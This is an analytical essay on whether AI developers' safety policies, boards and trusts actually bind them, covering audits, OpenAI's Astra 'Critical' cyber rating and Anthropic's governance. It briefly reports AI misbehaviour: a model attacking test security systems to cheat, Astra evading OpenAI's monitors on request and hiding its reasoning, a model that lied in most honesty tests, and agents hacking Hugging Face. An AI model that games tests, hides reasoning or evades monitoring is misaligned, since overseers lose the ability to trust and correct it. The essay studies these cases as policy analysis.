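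The evidence that central bank independence lowers inflation is fairly good for rich countries. In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 of them and found lower inflation where central banks were more independent, with no visible loss of growth or jobs. But voters who hate inflation may both support an independent bank and punish governments that let prices rise, so independence may explain only part of the difference. In 1992, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti had found no such link between inflation and legal independence in developing countries, though turnover among central bank governors did predict inflation there.

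Laws can be a poor guide to how independent a central bank really is. Forder (2000), in *Traps in the measurement of independence and accountability of central banks*, argues that scores based on reading statutes aren't enough for a legislature to decide whether to adopt a proposal. The power to dismiss a central bank's head is an obvious weak point even in rich countries. Forking Paths' *Jerome Powell and the Authoritarian Sirens of Odysseus* uses Elster's idea of binding oneself in advance to argue that it would be devastating if President Trump fired Powell, whom he had appointed to chair the Federal Reserve.

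Supporters and critics also disagree about how far to trust the bankers. The Richmond Fed, which is not a neutral judge because it is part of the US central bank, argues that a credible bank keeps inflation expectations steady when prices jump temporarily, and that the Fed remains accountable by reporting regularly to Congress. Forder (2022), in *The fallacies of central bank independence*, mocks the European Union's rules, under which governments promise not to try to influence the European Central Bank. He says the rules presume that the bank has all the wisdom as well as all the power, since nobody may offer it a persuasive argument. Elster also worries that a bank's board might turn out to be disastrously rigid, or care more about its standing with other central bankers than about the public. He suggests letting a large majority of the legislature dismiss the board.

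An AI developer's safety commitment is harder to check than a central bank's inflation target. Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, and anyone can compare them with the target. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for how close a model is to helping someone build a weapon, so it matters much more who makes that judgement and who can check it.

### Five features that decide strength

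How firmly a commitment binds depends on who can amend it, how difficult and slow it is to amend, who judges whether the condition is met, who can verify that judgement, and who can penalize a breach. The table applies these questions to Ulysses, to a typical independent central bank, and to a safety policy that a company can change by itself.

| Feature | Ulysses | Independent central bank | Policy a company can change alone |
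|---|---|---|---|
| Who can amend | Only the crew, once he is tied up | The legislature | The company |
| Cost and delay | He can't get free alone | A new law or a constitutional amendment | A meeting and some bad publicity |
| Who judges | The crew | Officials whom ministers can't instruct | The company |
| Who can verify | Everyone on board | Anyone who reads the inflation figures | Mostly the company's own staff |
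| Who can penalize | Nobody needs to | Voters and investors, if the government interferes | Employees, customers and critics |

Weak limits on amendment can undermine a commitment that is otherwise strong. Under Poland's constitution in the early 1990s, parliament could overturn rulings of the constitutional court. An ordinary law required a two-thirds majority to do so, but a simple majority could change that law, so Elster calls the requirement essentially fictitious. In India, parliament regularly responded to defeats in the supreme court by amending the constitution, which Elster considers perfectly legal but contrary to the purpose of having a constitution. A developer that can amend its own policy can likewise escape a commitment without violating the policy.

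A company that judges its own models may not need to rewrite its commitment to avoid acting on it, because it can persuade itself that the evidence is still ambiguous. An outside judge has less reason to do this, but also knows less about the model and may not respond to a good argument for an exception. Verification is a separate matter, because a company could keep the decision for itself and still let outsiders see the evidence. If outsiders can't see the evidence, the company can't stake its reputation on the promise, because they won't know whether it was kept.

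A penalty may not bind if whoever would receive it can be paid to cancel it. Schelling noticed this in his own example of the house, where the seller could offer the man who holds the buyer's bet a small sum to cancel it, and otherwise threaten to sell for $16,000, which would leave the man with nothing. Suppose an AI developer had promised a charity $50 million if it ever failed to pause. When the time came, it could offer the charity $5 million to release it from the promise, and say that otherwise it would pause and the charity would get nothing. The charity would be better off accepting. Schelling suggests making such bets with many people, so that buying them all off costs too much. In another example, he imagines institutions whose success depends on never renegotiating. A regulator could be in that position, because if it let one developer off cheaply, the next would expect the same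 discount.

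## Whether scaling policies changed what developers did

A scaling policy may change how a company acts even if the company can rewrite it. Engineers may work harder to avoid embarrassing the company, and executives may hesitate to ignore something they signed. But compliance doesn't show that the policy had any effect, because the company might have done the same things without it.

Audits that compare many companies mostly test whether developers did what they said. Better evidence of whether a policy made them do it comes from the few cases in which a model came close to a threshold and keeping the promise meant giving something up.

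### What sixteen companies could show

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its first scaling policy, seven companies signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House's request. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights, and report the models' limitations, but none of the commitments involved pausing.

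Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 scores. Two of the four authors scored every item separately. They agreed on 363 (76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, so leaks and press reports didn't count.

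The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged about 40.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three points each. One passage in the conference paper by Wang and colleagues gives the average as 23 percent, but the paper's scores for individual companies are too low to produce that figure.

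A company that scored zero here may still have protected its models. The companies had promised to secure the weights, not to publish how they did it, and a detailed description could help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they think most companies could disclose more without any risk, since at least one company had earned each of the three points. Their method, which comes from an earlier index of developers' transparency, counts anything undisclosed as a failure. That is a reasonable way to find out what the public can check.

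The method can also give companies higher scores than they deserve. The average for watermarking was 92 percent, largely because half the companies made no models that produce images or sound and so got full marks automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two organizations in that field, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material there. This was partly a problem with the wording of the commitment. The companies had committed "generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy, and it is hard to say what would count as breaking such a promise.

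The audit provides little evidence of whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would surely have done so anyway to sell those models. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, well above the later group, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted those companies' existing practices better. Sharing information with the government would be better evidence of an effect, because it brings no obvious commercial benefit. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for this, by agreeing to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

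### A harsher set of grades

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports on a July 2026 assessment that covers more than disclosure. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents and reporting, and on a survey that five of the companies completed.

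Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts".

These grades measure something different from the White House scores, which is why OpenAI can get 83 percent on one and a C on the other. Wang and colleagues asked whether companies could show they had kept their promises. The institute's reviewers also asked whether the companies' efforts would be enough to control a very capable system, and thought they would not. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that the panel included researchers who share its fears, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger. Someone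 who thinks such systems are far off, or easy to control, would give higher grades on the same evidence.

The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. It is clearly right about Anthropic, but for OpenAI "weakened" seems fairer than "eliminated", since its framework still contains an instruction to halt development in some circumstances.

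Mistral replied that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also said that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Mistral had agreed in Seoul to publish a policy, but METR's list of published policies still included none from the company. Its complaint about the grading may be fair, but it doesn't explain why the policy was missing.

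Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. As evidence, he said that more than half of them now take part, whereas almost none were interested at first. Companies that fill in a questionnaire probably care about their grade, though they could improve it by writing better documents.

### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

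The best evidence that a scaling policy changed a developer's behaviour comes from Anthropic. Its policy required the level 3 safeguards once a model could give people with modest skills serious help in making chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 the company could no longer rule this out for a new model, so it released the model with those safeguards.

Anthropic says it developed its classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers, to comply with that standard. Karnofsky goes further in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he says he believes the company would not have made its models as hard to misuse without "something very much like" its scaling policy, the RSP.

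His account is convincing because he describes how it happened. Researchers chose to work on the classifiers largely because the policy pressured the company to resist jailbreaks. The officer in charge of the policy met regularly with people from many departments and took part in decisions that might weaken the filters. Anthropic also published a report explaining why it thought it met the standard. Afterward, when someone proposed exempting a customer or loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. Silver recommends something similar for companies whose employees carry on as before after executives make a resolution.

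The policy clearly affected what Anthropic's security staff worked on, but it is less clear whether it made the company much safer from theft. It led them to put much of their effort into limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes it slower to steal something as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. He also thinks that even without these limits, Anthropic would probably have met the narrower reading of its security standard, which left out sophisticated insiders.

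Anthropic says it introduced the safeguards at "reasonable costs" but gives no figures. Karnofsky isn't sure the work on jailbreaks was worth the energy it took.

Anthropic might have done some of this without a policy. No developer wants a terrorist to use its model, and in June 2025 OpenAI described similar steps as its own models approached its threshold for biological risk. But OpenAI had a policy too, so the comparison doesn't show whether the policies or a shared fear of scandal led the companies to act. Karnofsky and Anthropic have some interest in crediting the policy, but Karnofsky praised it while arguing for removing its central promise, so loyalty is unlikely to explain his praise. Anthropic would probably have had some kind of filters anyway, and the policy probably made them stronger and harder to switch off.

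The policy worked because the company could meet the standard without pausing or sacrificing the model, and could still release it on roughly the terms it wanted. Karnofsky himself wrote in February 2026 that he didn't believe such a policy would lead any leading developer to slow down significantly on its own. Six months later, OpenAI came closer to slowing down in this way than he might have expected.

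### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

OpenAI first published its version of a scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The current thresholds are High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company was introducing stricter security, including isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the weights. It had begun monitoring Astra whenever the model acted as an agent, even in training, and was pausing any work on Astra that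 didn't yet meet the new requirements. The pause was therefore narrower than the Straits Times headline *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) might suggest.

On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model attacked a hardened web browser. When the browser opened a file Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In another test, on 20 recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

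OpenAI released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. It had judged the safeguards good enough, but it restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a limited group of testers, as *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) had reported it would.

### What the framework required

The table compares OpenAI's rules for a model at the Critical level with what it did.

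| | Further development | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Framework of December 2023 | Only if safeguards reduce the risk to "high" or lower | Only if safeguards reduce the risk to "medium" or lower |
| Framework of April 2025 | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| What OpenAI did with Astra | Paused work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest | Released the model when it judged the safeguards sufficient |

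The 2025 rules still seem to have been in force. In a separate document about its legal obligations, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in September, it linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tells the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model only until the company has specified a suitable standard. It doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard or get anyone else to approve it. OpenAI may have written one internally in August, in which case it could continue any work that complied. The framework also says that OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model reached this level, but it doesn't promise an update, so linking to the old version in September doesn't establish that the company broke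 its word.

Even so, someone who read those words in 2025 would probably have expected OpenAI either to stop work on Astra altogether or to explain which standard allowed it to continue. *Path to Astra* describes many individual safeguards but doesn't set out a general standard for Critical models, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI followed its rule or interpreted it generously. The framework leaves that judgement to the company. An internal group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

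The condition for release also became vaguer between 2023 and 2025. Under the first version, safeguards had to bring a Critical model down two levels on OpenAI's scale before the company could release it. The 2025 version requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the 2025 version, argues that this phrase is almost meaningless because it would be an adequate standard for any level of danger. OpenAI used nearly the same phrase when it cleared Astra for release.

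The 2023 version also asked for "dependable evidence" that a Critical model was well aligned. The evidence for Astra is mixed. OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra reveals less in its written reasoning than Sol did, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to try. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

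In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz had already rejected the idea that several layers of ordinary safeguards could handle High and probably even Critical dangers. OpenAI relied on such layers for Astra. Astra itself refused 91.5 percent of requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol, and OpenAI depended on classifiers and monitoring to catch much of what got through.

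### Whether the framework caused the pause

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents hacked into Hugging Face. It held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting the biggest on August 28, and was still holding back some small experimental runs on September 1. OpenAI also says that monitoring Astra's use of tools for outside customers takes significant computing power, and that its safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. These measures were a real burden, but the company still released its best model in early September.

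Most of these measures might have been taken without the framework. The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, which was unrelated to Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 18, cites both the incident and Astra's possible rating as reasons for caution. Anthropic also stopped some training after incidents involving its own models that summer, although its policy no longer contained a general duty to pause.

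An earlier case at OpenAI suggests that the incident mattered a great deal. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that rating should have triggered safeguards against the model itself acting against human wishes. In its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no reliable way of testing.

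Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, disputed that the wording was ambiguous. The text of the framework mostly supports them. It requires safeguards against misalignment before a company-wide rollout of any model rated High for cybersecurity. That requirement doesn't mention autonomy, which appears only in the description of the risk beside it. Elsewhere, the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is rated High or Critical in *any* category.

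In February, when nothing had gone wrong, OpenAI crossed the High threshold and interpreted its rules in a way that let it continue. In August, it paused as it approached the Critical threshold just after an embarrassing accident. The two cases aren't equivalent, because Critical is a much more dangerous level than High. But if the framework had been the main cause of OpenAI's caution in August, it should have had more effect in February.

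The framework probably did affect how quickly and openly OpenAI made the August decision. OpenAI had a written definition of Critical and a category ready for Astra's results. After a few days of tests, the company reached a conclusion one night and published it the next day. The new controls were also a substantial change. METR reported in October, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began.

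OpenAI doesn't seem to have exaggerated the danger in its announcement, although a developer's fear of its own model can be good advertising. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off. It said the result supported the Critical rating OpenAI had given both models. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, eleven weeks after it first gave a model that rating. The threshold had little lasting effect on the company's pace, though it may have changed its safeguards.

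### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

By the time Anthropic reached its most serious threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, crossing it no longer required the company to stop. Doing so could only trigger the company's conditional promises to delay and, in some cases, an outside review of its Risk Reports.

METR reviewed the Risk Report Anthropic published in August and said it understated how much AI was accelerating the company's work. Anthropic then gave METR internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on November 5. METR thought AI assistance with research probably explained most of the doubling in the company's speed at well-specified tasks.

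Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and future models rather than its current models.

Anthropic could have delayed accepting that it had met the threshold. METR had measured progress on well-specified tasks, which are the easiest for AI to speed up, while the policy's threshold concerns AI progress as a whole. Under the old policy, Karnofsky had felt great pressure to conclude that models fell short of such thresholds. This time, the company treated the threshold as met before its current models had clearly met it.

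The policy may have influenced this admission less than METR and the company's lawyers did. METR's criticism came first, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits. Anthropic also had little to lose, since the admission didn't oblige it to stop anything immediately and investors may like to hear that a company's research is speeding up. Without the policy, though, Anthropic would have had no defined threshold to report on, and METR's estimate would have been harder to compare with the company's promises.

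METR's work also shows how much an outside reviewer depends on the company it reviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it thought publication could help other developers speed up. Anthropic may well be right, but readers then have to take METR's word for the result.

At the end of November, Anthropic delayed training by six weeks. This was probably its biggest sacrifice that month, and the one hardest to attribute to a written rule.

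### Missing tests and late frameworks

Developers have also broken commitments that were much easier to keep. Gallagher describes findings by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. Because the group looks for violations, its cases are not a fair sample of what companies do. But it put at least some of its questions to the companies, and their replies are informative.

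Google's framework commits it to new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The update scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, Google said that additional evaluations had confirmed the update was safe.

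Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model, and that people therefore used a new frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the old one. This is plausible, but Google hadn't confirmed it. If Google did run the additional tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model and only failed to tell the public in time, though publishing the results would have taken very little effort.

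xAI's case is less ambiguous. It published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. The new version contained an unusually precise rule. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models say what they believe.

A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it writes and runs code than when it chats, which seems right. The company could also have written an exception for coding models into the rule a week earlier. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the score is just under the limit only if it measures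 how often the model lied.) xAI may have worked on the model's honesty until it passed. If so, the rule had some effect, but a small one, since the model still lied in nearly half of the tests.

Gallagher blames these failures on competition. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made a similar argument in July 2024, when they predicted that developers would easily discard scaling policies "once they become inconvenient". They thought investors wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Commercial pressure explains why a company might avoid a long pause, but it is a poor explanation for why xAI's framework was six months late, because no rival could have gained much if xAI had written it on time.

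Silver's account of routines fits the late framework better. Companies have well-practised procedures for launching a product and few for checking the launch against a promise, so it goes ahead unless someone has the authority to delay it. Anthropic had given an officer that authority before May 2025, and its filters were better as a result. But with Grok Code Fast 1, xAI can hardly have overlooked a rule it had published the week before. Either it never meant the limit to cover a model it was about to release, or it decided the release mattered more.

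## Whether boards and trusts can enforce a company's mission

A developer's executives usually decide whether to follow its safety policy, and they are also the people who most want the next launch. A board or trust above them can hold the company to its own judgement. Suppose a developer has resolved not to release any model that fails a certain safety test, but a model fails and the chief executive wants to release it anyway. If the board stops the launch, the company has shown something like self-control, even though its most powerful officer gave in. If the board gives in too, the company is weak-willed, even if every director privately thinks the launch is a mistake.

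To stop the launch, the directors first have to find out that the model failed, and they normally depend on the executives to tell them. They also need a legal right to block the release or replace the person who ordered it. They have to be independent enough to want to use that right, which is harder for a director whose own shares would fall. Finally, the company has to survive the dispute, because even if the board wins the vote, it will have little left to govern if the staff leave.

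### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including its commercial arm. On November 17, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that employees revolted, investors put the board under huge pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

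An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had prompted the dismissal. The board was therefore not enforcing a safety promise, and the evidence doesn't show that safety lost to money. The episode is still the clearest test so far of whether an AI developer's board can remove a leader whom the staff want to keep, and this board couldn't. The complaint about candour also matters, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't be sure of hearing about a failed safety test.

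The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make the dismissal last. As an invented example, suppose the directors value the company at 6 with the current chief executive, 8 with a new one if the staff stay, and 2 if the staff leave. If the chance that they leave is *p*, a dismissal is worth 8 − 6*p* on average, which is better than keeping the chief executive only if *p* is below one third. Staff who understand this have a reason to threaten to leave even if most of them would rather stay.

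The directors abandoned their judgement about Altman within days, which may have been weakness of will, but they had also learned how strongly the staff would react. A board that cares about a mission may reasonably prefer a company led by someone it distrusts to a company without employees. The board's mistake may have come earlier, if it dismissed Altman without finding out whether the staff would accept the dismissal.

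### OpenAI after its restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation holds only 26 percent of the shares, which in most companies would be too few to outvote the other shareholders. But under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, it keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the corporation.

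The memorandum also gives explicit powers to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The power to halt a release is useful when people disagree about what OpenAI's rules require. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it argued that its framework didn't require certain safeguards for that model, and critics disputed its reading. In a dispute like that, the committee could halt the release without having to show that the release broke the rules.

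The committee would, however, be overruling the people who run the company. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first public warning about the model, so if the committee asked for more time, it can't have asked for much.

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and she said "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The overlap also weakens the foundation's power to remove commercial directors, since its own directors would largely be removing themselves.

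OpenAI has kept some of its foundation's directors off the commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. The safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. He can't block decisions, but he can hear what the commercial directors hear, so the foundation depends less on executives' summaries.

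Aprill also says that outsiders can hardly tell how well OpenAI is governed, because it doesn't have to publish much. And nothing in the new structure stops the staff from threatening to leave again. Still, the committee's power to hold back a single model is probably easier to use than the old board's power to dismiss Altman. Employees are less likely to resign over a few weeks' delay than over the loss of a leader they admire, and OpenAI's pause in training in the summer of 2026 led to no comparable revolt.

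### The case for Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried to solve the problem of independence by giving power to people who would gain nothing from the company's success. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it argued that ordinary corporate law pushes directors towards the interests of stockholders. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, who often receive part of their pay in shares. The general public would suffer from an AI disaster but, unlike customers and workers, can't bargain with the company.

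Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh the public's interests, but the legal form doesn't make them answer to anyone who represents those interests. Anthropic therefore created a special class of stock, Class T, and gave it to a trust with five trustees, which the company described as "a different kind of stockholder". The stock lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors.

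Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain the trust's legal design, which they helped draft as the company's outside lawyers. Most trusts serve particular beneficiaries, but this one serves a purpose, which is the same as the company's. The trustees can request any information that is reasonably appropriate to that purpose. Anthropic may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable effort.

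According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance about certain major actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a majority of the company's shares. Notice doesn't let the trustees block these actions, but it gives them time to ask the directors they elected to object.

Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity and don't share in its profits, though it does pay them for their work. The company's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees now choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive, and they serve one-year terms. Short terms let the trustees replace a colleague who isn't doing the job, but a trustee in a long dispute with management may need the others' support to stay on until it is resolved.

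Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, calls Anthropic's governance one of the most interesting experiments of its kind. But he told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people as trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' part in selecting the initial trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

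Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it wasn't yet ready to recommend it to others. It expected the trustees to deal with extreme events, not to interfere in ordinary commercial decisions. For example, the company said, the trust could ensure that leaders had an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect them against theft by states, instead of prioritizing the race to market.

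In February 2026, Anthropic turned its safeguard against theft by states into a recommendation to the whole industry. The trustees may have agreed that the company couldn't achieve this protection alone. But the company had named it as something the trust could help to ensure, so the trustees' view of the change would reveal a lot about the trust's purpose.

### Four seats and three directors

Anthropic planned to let the trust elect one of its five directors at first, then two, then three, and promised it a majority within four years. The board has since grown to seven directors, four of whom the trust elects.

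The trust hasn't kept all four of its board seats filled. In October 2026, loops counted three directors elected by the trust: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital.

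This left the board with three directors the trust had elected and three it hadn't. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive broke ties. So if the trust's directors had voted to hold back a model and the other three had voted to release it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided.

The trust's directors seem to have held a majority for only about a month, from when Narasimhan joined in April 2026 until Kreps left. They apparently had no majority in February, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, so the trust may not have had the votes to stop the change. That weakens any argument that the trust consented by not stopping it.

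A five-month vacancy also suggests that the trust would be too slow in an emergency. Its main power is to change the board, but finding a suitable director takes time, and a company can decide on a release in a few weeks. The trust was also slow to replace its own trustees after two of the first five left within about eight months of the announcement. A trust could act faster if it kept a list of people who had already agreed to serve.

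The trustees also cannot simply order the company to stop. Anthropic says in its prospectus that they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They choose directors and give advice, the directors oversee the executives, and the executives run the company. Frazier says he hasn't seen any explicit requirement that executives leave the decision to release a dangerous model to the board.

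The trust's more direct rights, to ask for outside reviews and to approve some risky decisions, come from a scaling policy that Anthropic can rewrite, so they bind the company much less firmly than the rights that come with the trust's stock.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 raised more money than any before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Thousands of new investors could have put its directors under the kind of pressure the trust was meant to counter, but the company gave its founders extra votes before the sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, both describe five classes of stock with the same division of power.

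| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and others including the founders | General matters, with 49.9 percent of the votes in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the votes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
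| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |

Only Class A and Class N stock carry a right to share in the company's profits. General matters include electing the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders' stock is a single share, and selling more Class A stock doesn't dilute that share's votes.

The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote. If at least four of the seven agree, they win any general vote, even if every other shareholder opposes them. If no majority of the founders can agree, the share votes in the same proportions as Class A (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). For example, if 60 percent of the Class A votes favour a proposal, 60 percent of the Class F votes do too, so the proposal passes and the ordinary shareholders have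 decided the outcome.

Founders of technology companies often keep control in similar ways. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. At Anthropic, a founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep their part in the Class F vote, but can lose it by selling too many.

Anthropic defends the arrangement by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026, a reprinted Reuters report). It also warns investors that its decisions may hurt its financial interests. A company that wants to be able to pause needs some freedom from ordinary shareholders, because if they could replace the directors, they might do so after the first expensive delay.

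Shielding the founders from investors still leaves the company exposed to the founders themselves. Unlike the trustees, they have a financial stake in the company. Each holds about 240 million shares, which were worth around $17 billion at the bottom of the price range Anthropic gave in November. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares to charity, but at that price each would still keep shares worth more than $3 billion. They also run the company, so they are among the people a governing body may need to restrain.

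Two filed agreements also irrevocably give Dario Amodei the votes of charities that own Anthropic stock (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). These votes hardly matter while the founders agree, because the founders already have 50.1 percent. They could matter if the founders split, since the Class A votes would then decide.

### When employees can overrule the trust

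The founders can't use their 50.1 percent to elect or remove the trust's directors, because only Class T stock votes on those seats. But they may be able to block the trust with employees' help. According to a TechCrunch report, which the Chinese news site Ifeng summarized in October, one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve, and the company's employees then vote on the question.

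The founders elect three directors and the trust can elect three without the committee's approval, so whoever fills the designated seat could decide who controls the company. If the trust and the founders seriously disagree about whether to release a model, the employees could in effect choose between them. Mowshowitz similarly concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

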